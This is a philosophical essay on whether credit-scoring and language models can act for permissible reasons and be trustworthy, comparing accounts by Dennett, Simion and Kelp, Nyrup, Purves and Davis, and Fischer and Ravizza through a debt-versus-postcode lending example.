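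The credit model does not act for reasons on either theory. Its figure for an applicant's debts might count as a very simple belief, but nothing in the model is a desire to avoid bad loans. The developers had that aim when they fitted the model, and the lender had it when choosing the threshold. The model also contains nothing like the thought that debts are a reason for refusal. The weight on debts lowers the score, and a person looking at the formula interprets this as treating debts as a reason.

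The language model produces sentences that would express the required attitudes if a loan officer wrote them. But it learned to write from texts by people who had beliefs and desires, so it would probably produce such sentences whether or not it had beliefs and desires itself. John Searle objected in 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it (quoted in Gudmunsen, *Artificial Moral Agency*, 2023). Any meaning the symbols have, he argued, is in the minds of the people who write the program, supply its inputs and interpret its outputs. If Searle is right, the model's sentences refer to the applicant's debts only in the way that a printed form does.

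Some people who think beliefs have content don't accept this. According to representational theories, believing something involves having an internal representation of it. On that view, whether the language model believes that the applicant is in debt depends on what is going on inside it, and the paragraph it prints is only indirect evidence. Even if the model does represent her debts, it could still have no desire to avoid bad loans, and Davidson's view requires both the belief and the desire.

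### Reasons as good predictions

Daniel Dennett's theory requires much less. He describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one relies on what its parts are for. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and asks what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Nobody could predict its moves by following its circuits, but anyone who knows the game can predict many of them by supposing that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett calls anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance an intentional system.

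Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, discusses the systems that now assess credit-worthiness, the risk of reoffending and entitlement to welfare. He groups human beings with large neural networks because even experts cannot follow how either reaches an answer. Courts and companies still routinely explain people's decisions by their beliefs and desires. They might say, for example, that a judge was lenient because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that an explanation with roughly this structure is often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified, provided it tracks how the system behaves. It need not describe the system's inner workings, although he accepts that some cases require a deeper explanation.

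Dennett's stance is not warranted for an object as simple as an alarm clock, or for a credit model with a short formula, since a lender can predict the model's output exactly by doing the arithmetic. It may be useful to think of a model with millions of weights as a cautious lender who dislikes unstable incomes. The stance is more useful still for the language model. Someone who treats it as an adviser that has read the file and wants to apply the policy can predict a good deal, including how its recommendation will change if the bank rewrites the policy.

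The two credit models are a problem for any view on which successful prediction is enough for a system to count as acting for a reason. Suppose an observer treats each model as a lender that wants repayment and believes that heavy debts make it unlikely. Her predictions are equally good for both models on every past application, so the view implies that Model B refuses people because of their debts. That description fails only in cases that have not arisen, such as an applicant who pays off her debts without moving house. The observer's predictions must therefore hold in such cases too. Otherwise, someone taking the intentional stance will attribute permissible reasons to systems that do not use them.

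An observer can misinterpret the language model in the same way. If its recommendations depend partly on the applicant's writing style, an observer who treats it as a conscientious adviser will still predict most of them correctly, but one who interprets it as also favouring people who write well will predict them better. Dennett's theory thus allows a machine to have bad reasons as well as good ones, as the permissible-reasons condition requires.

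### Reasons as parts played in a decision

Functional theories identify a mental state by what causes it and what it does. A belief is a state that stands in the right causal relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. A desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. On these theories, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on its internal workings, but not on the material it is made of. On Dennett's stance, behaviour alone can be enough to attribute them.

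In Model A, the figure for an applicant's debts does very little of what a belief does. It comes from the application and affects only the score. A loan officer who believes that an applicant is in debt might suggest a smaller loan, ask how he plans to repay, or notice that the figure contradicts his bank statement. The language model can do these things too. Its written working also becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a sentence about debts can combine with a sentence about the policy to affect the recommendation. This is close to how beliefs work in a person's deliberation, provided the working really does influence the answer. The sentences alone don't show that it does.

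Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, also mentions a test for having concepts. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The credit model cannot recombine anything this way because it only computes one score from a fixed list of inputs. A language model can easily write the recombined sentences. Semler accepts that some existing AI systems use concepts accurately, but does not claim that accurate use is enough to possess them.

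Gudmunsen thinks many artificial systems already have beliefs and similar states in a functional sense, and defends this by comparing them with organisations. Philosophers of collective agency commonly hold that a company believes something when it is in a functional state that others can suitably interpret as a belief. If this is enough for a company, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a machine. The comparison is useful here because the bank is also a party to the lending decision. On a functional theory, the bank can have its own reason for refusing an applicant, which may differ from the consideration its model relied on.

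A functional theorist can also separate a reason from a mere cause in software that has no beliefs, desires or other attitudes. Suppose an applicant's debts are too large a number for the field, the program crashes, and the bank automatically refuses anyone whose application it cannot process. His debts caused the refusal, but the model never weighed them. He is in the same position as the man whose debts so alarmed a loan officer that she pressed the wrong key. When Model A works properly, by contrast, debts lower the score through a weight that the fitting procedure gave them because they helped to predict default. It seems reasonable to call the debts an operative reason in this case but not in the crash.

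The theories disagree most about the language model. It may lack reasons entirely on the belief-and-desire view, and it probably has them on Dennett's. On a functional view, whether it has reasons depends on how its working affects its recommendation. The credit model has no reasons on any demanding version of these theories, but it still has operative reasons in the modest sense, which is enough to distinguish Model A from Model B.

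### Whether consciousness is necessary

Some philosophers would deny that even the language model can act for reasons, because they think acting for moral reasons requires phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Skerker and colleagues think the beliefs and desires involved in acting for a reason probably depend on this kind of consciousness. According to Semler, Kenneth Himma says the same of deliberation and understanding, and Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing and so cannot respond to reasons or govern themselves.

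Semler argues against the view that intentional action requires feeling, taking belief, desire and intention in turn. Kaitlyn acts on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Semler replies to theories that define desire by pleasure that if satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things. Intentions seem to have more to do with planning than with feeling. Semler does accept that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning, but a machine could have this without feeling anything.

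However, Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and their ability to hold a belief without feeling it may depend on their being conscious in general. Semler notices a similar problem with companies. Some philosophers regard them as moral agents without consciousness, but companies have conscious members. Semler's best answer is that the leading theories explain belief in terms of representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, without reference to feeling. An opponent would have to show that all these theories are incomplete.

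Gudmunsen argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people are good at recognising moral agents but do not know who is conscious. One could reply that we do know other people are conscious, or that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. This answers the first reply, but it is less clear that it answers the second, since people may be judging non-humans by signs that usually, but not always, accompany moral agency.

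Rejecting the consciousness condition does not make present machines moral agents. Gudmunsen thought in 2023 that none qualified, because a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and artificial systems normally meet at most one of these conditions. For example, a system that gets its moral answers by deferring to people is not responsible for those answers. That might exclude a language model that follows a bank's written policy, although a loan officer who follows the same policy also defers to the bank, and the applicant's debts can still be her reason for refusing the loan.

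Much of this dispute is about moral agency, but the permissible-reasons condition requires something weaker. Kant's shopkeeper charges a fair price to make a profit, which is a permissible reason. Likewise, a lender needs to respond to debts and income, which are not moral concepts. Semler points out that concepts such as subtraction have no obvious connection with feeling, and debt seems similar. Other concepts, presumably including pain, are closer to experience, but Semler thinks that even a moral agent can grasp them without consciousness. If that is wrong, a machine might be able to refuse a loan for a permissible reason but not to shorten a sentence because of what prison would do to the offender's children.

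## Accounts of trustworthy AI that do not require motives

A credit model can have operative reasons without having motives. Model A, which scores applicants by their debts, might therefore count as trustworthy under an account that does not require motives, while Model B, which scores them by postcode, might not. Such accounts are hard to construct. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, Purves, Sturm and Madock argue that earlier accounts of trustworthy AI face a dilemma. Some reserve trustworthiness for full agents, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense. Others reduce it to reliability, so that even a good hammer would count as trustworthy. Purves, Sturm and Madock want an account under which AI systems, but not mere tools, can be trustworthy.

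They also distinguish an analysis of trustworthiness from the lists of criteria in policy documents. Fairness, accountability and transparency help people test whether a system is trustworthy, much as a thermometer helps a doctor test for infection, but they do not explain what trustworthiness is. A system could conceivably lack one of them and still be trustworthy. An analysis identifies the features that every trustworthy system must have, and the permissible-reasons condition would be part of an analysis because it states one such feature.

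Neither side of the dilemma helps an applicant who wants to know which model to trust. Neither model is trustworthy if only agents can be, and both are if reliability is enough and they are equally reliable. An account that avoids the dilemma might still treat the models alike, or distinguish them by something other than their reasons.

### Trustworthiness for agents only

Ryan argues that trust requires the trusted party to be capable of goodwill or of being held responsible for what it does. AI systems have neither capacity, so he thinks people can rely on them but not trust them. Joshua Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine, on the premise that trust is a relation between agents. Pepijn Al argues instead that trust serves a function in relations between people that it does not serve in their dealings with AI.

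Model A and Model B get the same verdict under all three views, but the views do not imply that the difference between the models is unimportant. Bank officials are agents, so someone who agrees with Ryan can call them untrustworthy for adopting Model B, and the applicant's question is then about the officials.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that accounts based on goodwill or virtue are too closely modelled on human beings. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no, although nobody supposes that the car has a good character. Defenders of those accounts can reply that people are speaking loosely and mean only that the car is reliable. Kelp and Simion (2024), responding to critics in *Trustworthy AI*, say that this reply counts against the accounts, because it implies that people are mistaken about their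 own attitudes whenever they think they trust their cars.

They add a practical argument. Some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust these systems may be unwilling to rely on them. An account on which AI can be trustworthy could explain how trusting it can be rational. However, this shows only that it would be useful if AI could be trustworthy. If Ryan is right, the remedy is to convince patients that the system is reliable, though that may or may not be enough to change their behaviour.

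### Reliability and nothing more

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy think that nobody needs morally trustworthy AI and that it is enough to communicate how reliable a system is. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) consider the prior question of whether reliance is enough for trust.

Published reliability figures would give a loan officer much of what she needs to decide how heavily to weigh a model's scores, because she would know how often the scores have been right for similar applicants. The applicant has no such decision to make, because the bank decides how far to rely on the model.

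Model A and Model B would also have identical reliability scores, because the scores come from past applications, which don't include the hypothetical cases in which the models differ. An account based only on measured reliability therefore includes no version of the permissible-reasons condition. It may still be the right account for tools that affect only their users.

### Functions and the obligations they bring

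Simion and Kelp's own account starts from the general view that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, whatever the motive. Someone is more trustworthy the stronger her disposition to meet an obligation, and the more of the relevant obligations she is disposed to meet. The context determines which obligations are relevant and how strong the disposition must be. For example, when Ann's patients call her a trustworthy physician, they may have different tasks in mind than the hospital's stakeholders do.

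To apply this to AI, Simion and Kelp have to explain how a machine can have obligations. They derive obligations from functions, and artefacts can have two kinds of function. A design function comes from the designer's intentions, so even an invention that never works can have one. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, which benefited the creatures that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife has the function of cutting for both reasons, since its designer meant it to cut and people keep making knives because knives have cut well.

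Anything with a function is subject to norms about how it should work. A heart should beat at a normal rate because that reliably pumps blood in normal conditions, and a heart that beats abnormally is malfunctioning. This "should" does not presuppose that hearts have minds. An AI system likewise ought to work in the way that fulfils its function. Simion and Kelp treat these norms as the system's obligations, and hold that it is trustworthy at a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet them.

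If a system's design function and etiological function conflict, the etiological one prevails. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design requires, yet it is less trustworthy than an ordinary diagnostic system. They argue that this is because diagnostic systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so one that cannot recognise them breaches a norm for systems of its kind.

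They use the same example against extending Hawley's account to machines. If a system's design determined its commitments, the faulty system would have kept all its commitments. Hawley's account also allows someone to be trustworthy by taking on very few commitments, but a self-driving car that refused every destination would not be trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp think their account explains when a property such as explainability belongs on a list of criteria. It does if the system needs that property to function properly. They suggest that credit-scoring systems probably have an obligation to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. Many of a diagnostic system's workings need not be explainable to patients, who would understand little of them however much was explained.

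### What the function of a credit model implies

The etiological function of credit models is presumably to predict default well enough that lenders keep using them. Model A and Model B do this equally well. Their design functions may differ, depending on what the bank asked for. If the bank told the developers to build a model that assesses applicants on their finances, Model B does not work as intended. If it asked only for accurate predictions, both models work as intended.

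Simion and Kelp's account might favour a model that uses a proxy for ethnicity even if the bank has explicitly instructed it to ignore ethnicity and its proxies. Suppose postcodes were such a proxy and predicted default better than debts did. The norm of predicting default reliably would then conflict with the bank's instruction, and on Simion and Kelp's view, norms from etiological functions override norms from design.

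The account's appeal to dispositions may not be enough to fault Model B. A disposition covers cases that have not yet arisen, and Model B is disposed to refuse a newcomer with few debts who moves into a marked-down district. But the obligations that come from functions apply only in normal conditions. If the conditions in which Model B has succeeded include the close match between debts and postcodes, its mistake about the newcomer may be no more a breach than a heart's failure to beat in a vacuum.

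Requiring decisions to be explainable does not solve the problem either. A bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her postcode lowered her score and that she could raise it by moving house, even if postcode was not a permissible reason for lowering it.

Simion and Kelp could argue that avoiding discrimination has become part of what credit models are for. They say that AI should be just insofar as being just is part of the functioning that explains its continued existence. If regulators and the public would not tolerate discriminatory models, their toleration helps to explain why lenders still use credit models. Rune Nyrup, one of their critics, doubts that this is historically true, because algorithmic bias has only recently become a widely recognised concern. He also thinks the explanation is circular, because an account of trustworthiness should identify which systems merit trust,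 and it can't do this by pointing to whatever makes people more willing to trust them. A model might survive because it convinces people that it is unbiased when it isn't.

### A recommender that does its job

The best-known objection to the account concerns YouTube's recommendation system. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that machines can have functions and that functions can generate obligations, but questions which functions matter for trustworthiness. Cancer-diagnosis systems and FaceNet, which identifies faces, have representational functions, meaning that their job is to be accurate about the world. Many other systems have practical functions. AlphaCode writes useful computer code, and YouTube's recommender keeps people watching, which brings in advertising revenue.

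If practical functions count, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even by recommending conspiracy theories. Carter finds this unacceptable. If only representational functions count, neither the recommender nor AlphaCode is trustworthy, though AlphaCode has done nothing comparable.

Restricting the account to representational functions would not help the loan applicant. A credit model estimates a probability of default, so its function is representational, and Model B's estimates are as accurate as Model A's. In Nyrup's own lending example, a scoring model is very accurate overall but less accurate for a small minority, and a lender who wants to limit defaults has little reason to care. The model fulfils its function, so it counts as trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account, although such biased models are among the main reasons people call for trustworthy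 AI.

Kelp and Simion answer that trustworthiness is relative to a task. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right, because it has no such function. They compare it with a gang member who promptly carries out a killing that his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, however appalling the act. In their view, moral norms bear on whether and how people should use the recommender and whether they should modify it, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

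This reply is consistent, and it resembles the argument that the bank, not its software, owes applicants due consideration. On this view, Model B can be a trustworthy predictor of default even though the bank acts wrongly in using it. But the model's trustworthiness as a predictor does little for the applicant. The bank is roughly in the position of the boss, who can trust the gang member even though the gang member's victims have no reason to.

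The reply also treats a person and a machine differently when they do the same job. Kelp and Simion say that nurseries are subject to moral and social norms as well as the law, and that a nursery can be more trustworthy for meeting them. A loan officer is presumably subject to such norms too, so she becomes less trustworthy if she decides by postcode. If Model B replaces her and also decides by postcode, it breaches no obligation of its own. Kelp and Simion can defend this difference by saying that only the loan officer can have moral obligations. But then their account allows machines to be trustworthy by giving them different and much less demanding obligations.

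### Whether functions create obligations

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi questions the inference from having a function to having an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind determined to navigate vehicles. Her maker intended her to navigate, and she survives because she is good at it, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi sees no reason why a GPS device, which has a similar history, should have one.

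Kelp and Simion reply that a thing with a function is obliged to fulfil it only in normal conditions. A GPS device breaches no obligation if nobody ever installs it or if nobody drives the car it is in. This reply corrects Choi's statement of their view but does not answer his example. The engineered navigator could be in normal conditions, sitting in a working car with passengers, and still be free to take up another profession.

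A better answer might be that "obligation" means something weaker for machines than for people, as when we say that a heart ought to pump blood. Choi's navigator has no moral duty to navigate, but there may still be a way her navigating faculty ought to work. Carter defends Simion and Kelp's account along similar lines, noting that it requires only obligations that arise from functions and can allow that many human obligations have other sources. The weaker sense is a problem for anyone who connects trust with what people are entitled to, because a heart that ought to pump blood does not owe this to anyone. If a credit model's obligation to predict default is of the same sort, meeting it does not give the applicant anything she was owed.

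Choi's other objection is that trustworthiness can depend on more than obligations. If one device is obliged to navigate and another navigates equally well without being obliged to, the second seems at least as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion respond that most philosophers who write about acts beyond the call of duty accept that there is some obligation to perform them. Where there is no obligation, they doubt that doing more affects trustworthiness. A nursery that gives each child a sticker at the end of the week may be slightly preferable to an otherwise identical one, but it isn't more trustworthy.

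### Networks of people and software

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, thinks that goodwill is necessary for trustworthiness, as Ryan's side of the dilemma would suggest, but that current AI can still be trustworthy if "AI" refers to a network that includes the technology, its designers, the companies involved and the surrounding social and legal institutions. The technology has to be reliable, and the agents in the network have to be trustworthy.

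According to Kelp and Simion, Song also objects that their account implies that AI systems can betray people. They are willing to accept this. Hawley's account suggests that betrayal is the failure of something one was entitled to expect, rather than merely predicted. If that is right, and norms govern how an AI system should work, then in their view the system can betray its users. They also doubt that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, since believers trust in a God who they think could never fail them.

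Their main objection to Song's account is that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it has goodwill and all the machines are reliable. If goodwill and reliability are enough to make a network trustworthy, then a well-meaning bank and Model B form a trustworthy network.

Song could reply that real goodwill towards applicants includes trying to find out what the model relies on. That would rule out a careless bank, but not one that investigated conscientiously and missed the postcodes, even though its applicants would still be losing loans because of where they live. So if the network account distinguishes between the models at all, it does so by the care that people took over them. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) have since proposed rethinking the network account using a utility analysis with several dimensions and thresholds.

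### Obligations that come with a role

Nyrup accepts that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but proposes that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in the social practices it takes part in. AI systems take over tasks that people used to do, such as diagnosing an illness or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and they inherit some of the obligations that went with those tasks. They can have these obligations without being conscious or morally responsible.

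A system's obligations can differ from its predecessor's, because other people may adapt to its arrival. Part of the purpose of a medical diagnosis is to help patients understand their condition and make decisions about it. A diagnostic system that cannot explain anything may be acceptable if doctors who know the patient's case well can explain instead. But if doctors come to depend on the system so heavily that they no longer know their patients' cases well, Nyrup thinks the system acquires an obligation to explain.

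On this account, Model B looks clearly worse than Model A. If a model takes over a loan officer's assessment, the rule against deciding by ethnicity or a proxy for it should apply to the model too, and Model B breaches that rule with every score it produces. The breach lies in the grounds of the decision, so it remains even if the pattern in the city never changes. The account could also allow for a division of labour, with different norms for the model if officers assessed every applicant's finances independently and used it only to estimate the bank's total losses.

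The proposal depends on what determines which norms should govern a practice. As a first approximation, Nyrup suggests that they are the norms that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function. If the function of lending were simply to earn money for lenders, those norms might permit lenders to use postcodes in their decisions. Nyrup recognises that some practices serve unjust ends and would like to build moral commitments into the account, perhaps by counting something as a social practice only if it lets people coordinate in ways that benefit everyone or hold each other properly accountable.

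Kelp and Simion reply that such a definition may exclude the difficult cases. YouTube's recommender would then escape criticism because whatever it took part in would not count as a social practice. They also reject as implausible the simpler suggestion that AI systems are subject to moral norms because they play human-like roles. Machines have replaced people throughout manufacturing, they argue, and nobody thinks moral norms apply to an assembly robot.

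A defender of Nyrup's proposal can say that different roles contain different norms. A welder's role mostly concerns the quality and safety of welds, so a welding robot inherits those standards. A loan officer's role consists largely of norms about how to treat applicants, so a model that takes over her work inherits those norms. This helps explain where the obligations come from, but the defender still needs an independent view of which norms lending should have.

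### Trustworthy institutions

Purves, Sturm and Madock try to resolve their own dilemma by modelling trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions. They build on Walker's account of default trust and on Purves and Davis's account of institutional trust, which *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* sets out in detail.

In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Purves and Davis adapt Jones's account, on which a trustworthy person takes other people's reliance on her as a compelling reason. Institutions can be competent, but it is unclear whether they can take anything as a reason. Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi conclude that citizens cannot reasonably trust institutions, since institutions have no motives and citizens know too little about the motives of the people who work in them.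 Purves and Davis reply that people ordinarily speak of trusting or distrusting the police and the medical profession without knowing much about anyone's motives.

They therefore keep Jones's requirement of competence but replace the requirement about reasons with non-accidental responsiveness, which an institution's mechanisms and incentives are designed to produce. A police department can become more trustworthy by strengthening the division that investigates misconduct, and a city can go further by making that division a separate agency. These measures don't depend on improving officers' motives, and they may work partly by making officers afraid of being caught. On Jones's account, a person needs better reasons than fear to be fully trustworthy, so a teacher who marks fairly only because she fears discovery would not qualify.

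Purves and Davis say that readers who think trustworthiness requires motives can call the property "quasi-trustworthiness." They argue that it matters for the legitimacy of institutions under either name.

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, Purves, Sturm and Madock adapt this to AI. They require competence, responsiveness to the morally salient facts, and public evidence of both. They believe that only systems used for qualification problems, such as loan applications, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A credit model is therefore among their central cases. Their account excludes hammers, but it also excludes the self-driving cars that Simion and Kelp began with, so anyone who thinks a car can be trustworthy will find it too narrow.

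Model A and Model B are equally competent on the bank's records, but they differ in responsiveness if responding to a fact must be non-accidental, as Purves and Davis hold. In the lender's city, Model B's scores go down as debts go up, but only because of where indebted people live. Nobody at the bank arranged this correlation or would notice if it ended. Model B therefore does not respond to applicants' debts in the required sense, even if the correlation lasts forever. Model A does respond to them, but a bank that adopted it without checking for faults like Model B's would have been lucky, and relying on luck would make the bank less trustworthy.

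The account thus distinguishes between the models by their operative reasons, without assuming that either model regards anything as a reason. But it needs a way to determine which facts are morally salient. A lender who finds that postcodes predict repayment might claim that this fact is morally salient because bad loans harm the bank's depositors. To answer the lender, one must say which considerations the lender's role excludes, and the account alone does not specify them.

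### Evidence as part of trustworthiness

The requirement of public evidence goes beyond the permissible-reasons condition. Purves and Davis hold that a fully trustworthy institution gives the people who depend on it adequate reason to believe in its competence and responsiveness. They quote Baier's remark that most people cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. A bank that publishes its model's accuracy gives applicants evidence only of its competence, since Model A and Model B would have the same accuracy.

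Opaque systems make it hard to provide such evidence. Purves and Davis call an algorithm opaque if people cannot easily find out how much any one feature contributed to its result, or how the result affected the decision. The cause may be the algorithm's complexity, a lack of specialist knowledge, a trade secret, or officials who do not disclose how they used the result. They argue that opacity can undermine trustworthiness even if the algorithm is fair by reasonable standards and more accurate than people. A bank could therefore decide solely on applicants' debts and still fail to be trustworthy because it kept its method secret.

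Evidence probably does not belong in an analysis of trustworthiness. Arguing against Song, Kelp and Simion describe an impeccably trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with misleading evidence that she is untrustworthy. Nobody should trust her in these circumstances, but that does not make her less trustworthy. Likewise, if a rival spread false rumours about the bank's model, the model would be no less trustworthy.

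Purves and Davis's requirement is easier to defend if it concerns what an institution does rather than what people believe. Applicants cannot inspect a bank's model, and most cannot do without credit. A bank that withholds evidence from them fails to respond to their dependence on it, but a bank does not fail in this way if it publishes honest evidence and is slandered anyway. On this reading, secrecy is a fault in how the bank treats applicants, even if its model decides on entirely permissible grounds.

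### Which accounts keep the condition

Nyrup's account and that of Purves, Sturm and Madock both keep a version of the permissible-reasons condition, but they do not support its positive and negative forms equally. Suppose the bank has a third model that uses both debts and postcodes, and so satisfies the positive form but not the negative one. Under Nyrup's account, the model fails if the norms for assessing applicants exclude postcodes. It is less clear whether it fails under Purves, Sturm and Madock's institutional account, because the model does respond to debts, and a requirement to respond to salient facts does not obviously forbid responding to other facts too.

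Purves and Davis nearly fill this gap for courts and the police. They hold that citizens depend on these institutions for justice, among other things, and that justice includes at least equal treatment regardless of characteristics such as race, sex and religion. If applicants also depend on lenders for equal treatment, a bank that responds to their dependence must keep ethnicity and its proxies out of its decisions. The negative form then follows from the institutional account, but only with this further premise about lending.

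On Simion and Kelp's account, a model has to decide for permissible reasons only if its particular function requires it. If a bank builds a model to decide on finances alone, the model has an obligation to do so, at least until a better predictor is available, but a model designed merely to predict default has no such obligation. Their account excludes a coin toss because a coin predicts badly, not because the applicant's finances play no part in the decision.

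Song and Ryan can apply the condition only to people. A lender who knowingly uses Model B decides on excluded grounds, but a lender who doesn't know what the model uses may have no bad reasons. Criticising the second lender's decisions, and not only his diligence, requires applying the condition to the procedure. Nyrup and Purves, Sturm and Madock do this, so their accounts work only if there is a definite difference between a model that responds to an applicant's debts and one whose scores merely vary with them.

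## What responding to reasons requires of a learned model

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, gives the most detailed account of the difference between responding to a reason and merely varying with it. Fischer and Ravizza use the account to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person is responsible for an action only if it came from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way* that "mechanism" means little more than the way the action came about. Ordinary deliberation and secret electronic stimulation of the brain are two different mechanisms.

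Responsiveness consists of receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but if she would have seen no problem with $6 million, her responses would make no sense. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require an understandable pattern of recognition across many hypothetical cases.

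Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity. They require only one hypothetical case in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. If responsibility required acting on every sufficient reason, a thief who knew he shouldn't steal and stole anyway would not be responsible. But a single response with no pattern of recognition would be too little. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets that minimal standard but does not seem responsible on that basis, a difficulty Fischer and Ravizza call the problem of strange patterns.

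Alfred Mele raised an objection using the case of Fred, who has stayed indoors for ten years because he is afraid to go out. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, although he would have left the house if it had been on fire. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza answer that Fred is responsible, because his urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible. They add that he need not be blameworthy.

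Such a low standard for reactivity may be enough for responsibility, but it is not enough for trust, because an applicant needs a lender that regularly acts on the relevant considerations. A loan officer who knows she should ignore accents, and could ignore them, but doesn't, is responsible for her refusals and untrustworthy. A model that approved everyone in the north unless their debts exceeded ten million would react to debts about as weakly as Fred reacts to invitations.

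Regularity across applicants is still not enough. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise that yours is. His responses are regular enough for Fischer and Ravizza's account, yet he does not seem responsible for slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that a person must at least be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. The rule that marks down everyone named Aloysius could similarly prevent a model that otherwise handles debts well from responding to his. Aloysius wants the lender to respond to *his* debts, which its good record with other people does not ensure.

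### Why hypothetical cases matter

Fischer thinks responsibility depends on how an action actually came about, but his account also refers to things that never happened. He explains why with the example of a driver who steers his car to the right. The driver doesn't know that the steering is broken, so that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He still guided the car to the right in the normal way, although he could not have made it go left.

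In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), Fischer says that hypothetical cases matter only because they help specify the dispositions of what actually happened. Similarly, calling a glass fragile describes the glass as it is now by saying what would happen if someone dropped it. Model A always gives the same score for the same application, but we can still ask how it would score a different one.

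We have to keep the mechanism the same when we imagine these cases. Suppose the bank has a second program that would block any approval of a foreign applicant. Model A refuses a foreign applicant because of her debts, so the second program never runs. If an inspector reduced her debts on paper and reran the whole procedure, the bank would still refuse her, and he might wrongly conclude that her debts had played no part. He would have to test Model A separately to find out why it refused her. The bank would still be untrustworthy, because its procedure would refuse other foreign applicants for an excluded reason.

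### Tracking in automated systems

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapted this account to machines. Diplomats and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without defining it precisely. The paper proposed two necessary conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

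The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan turns on the television, sees Federer win a final, and concludes that he is this year's champion. Rain has interrupted play and the channel is showing last year's final, but Federer goes on to win this year's too. The fan's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. For Nozick, a person who knows something would not have believed it if it were false, and would have believed it if it were true.

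By the same standard, a weapon should register children near a target if there are any, and not if there are none. It should also behave differently if its commander's moral reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the required reliability depend on the purpose and do not demand perfection. They cite an anti-missile system in the Falklands war that classified an incoming Exocet as friendly because allies usually used that type of missile, even though Argentina had fired this one.

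Model B resembles the tennis fan. It may be right about every applicant in the test data, but it would have given an applicant the same score if her debts had been different.

### Whose reasons a system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose. The reasons may be those of designers, operators or legislators, so a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. For example, a commander might deploy a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon would track his reasons, and he would plainly be to blame.

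A bank's control over its model therefore does not guarantee applicants what they need. If bigoted managers chose Model B to refuse people of a particular ethnicity, the model would track their reasons very well. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track normative reasons, not just whatever motivates the people in charge. They hold that these reasons come from the roles people occupy. On that view, a credit model should track what the lender's role makes relevant, regardless of what its managers want.

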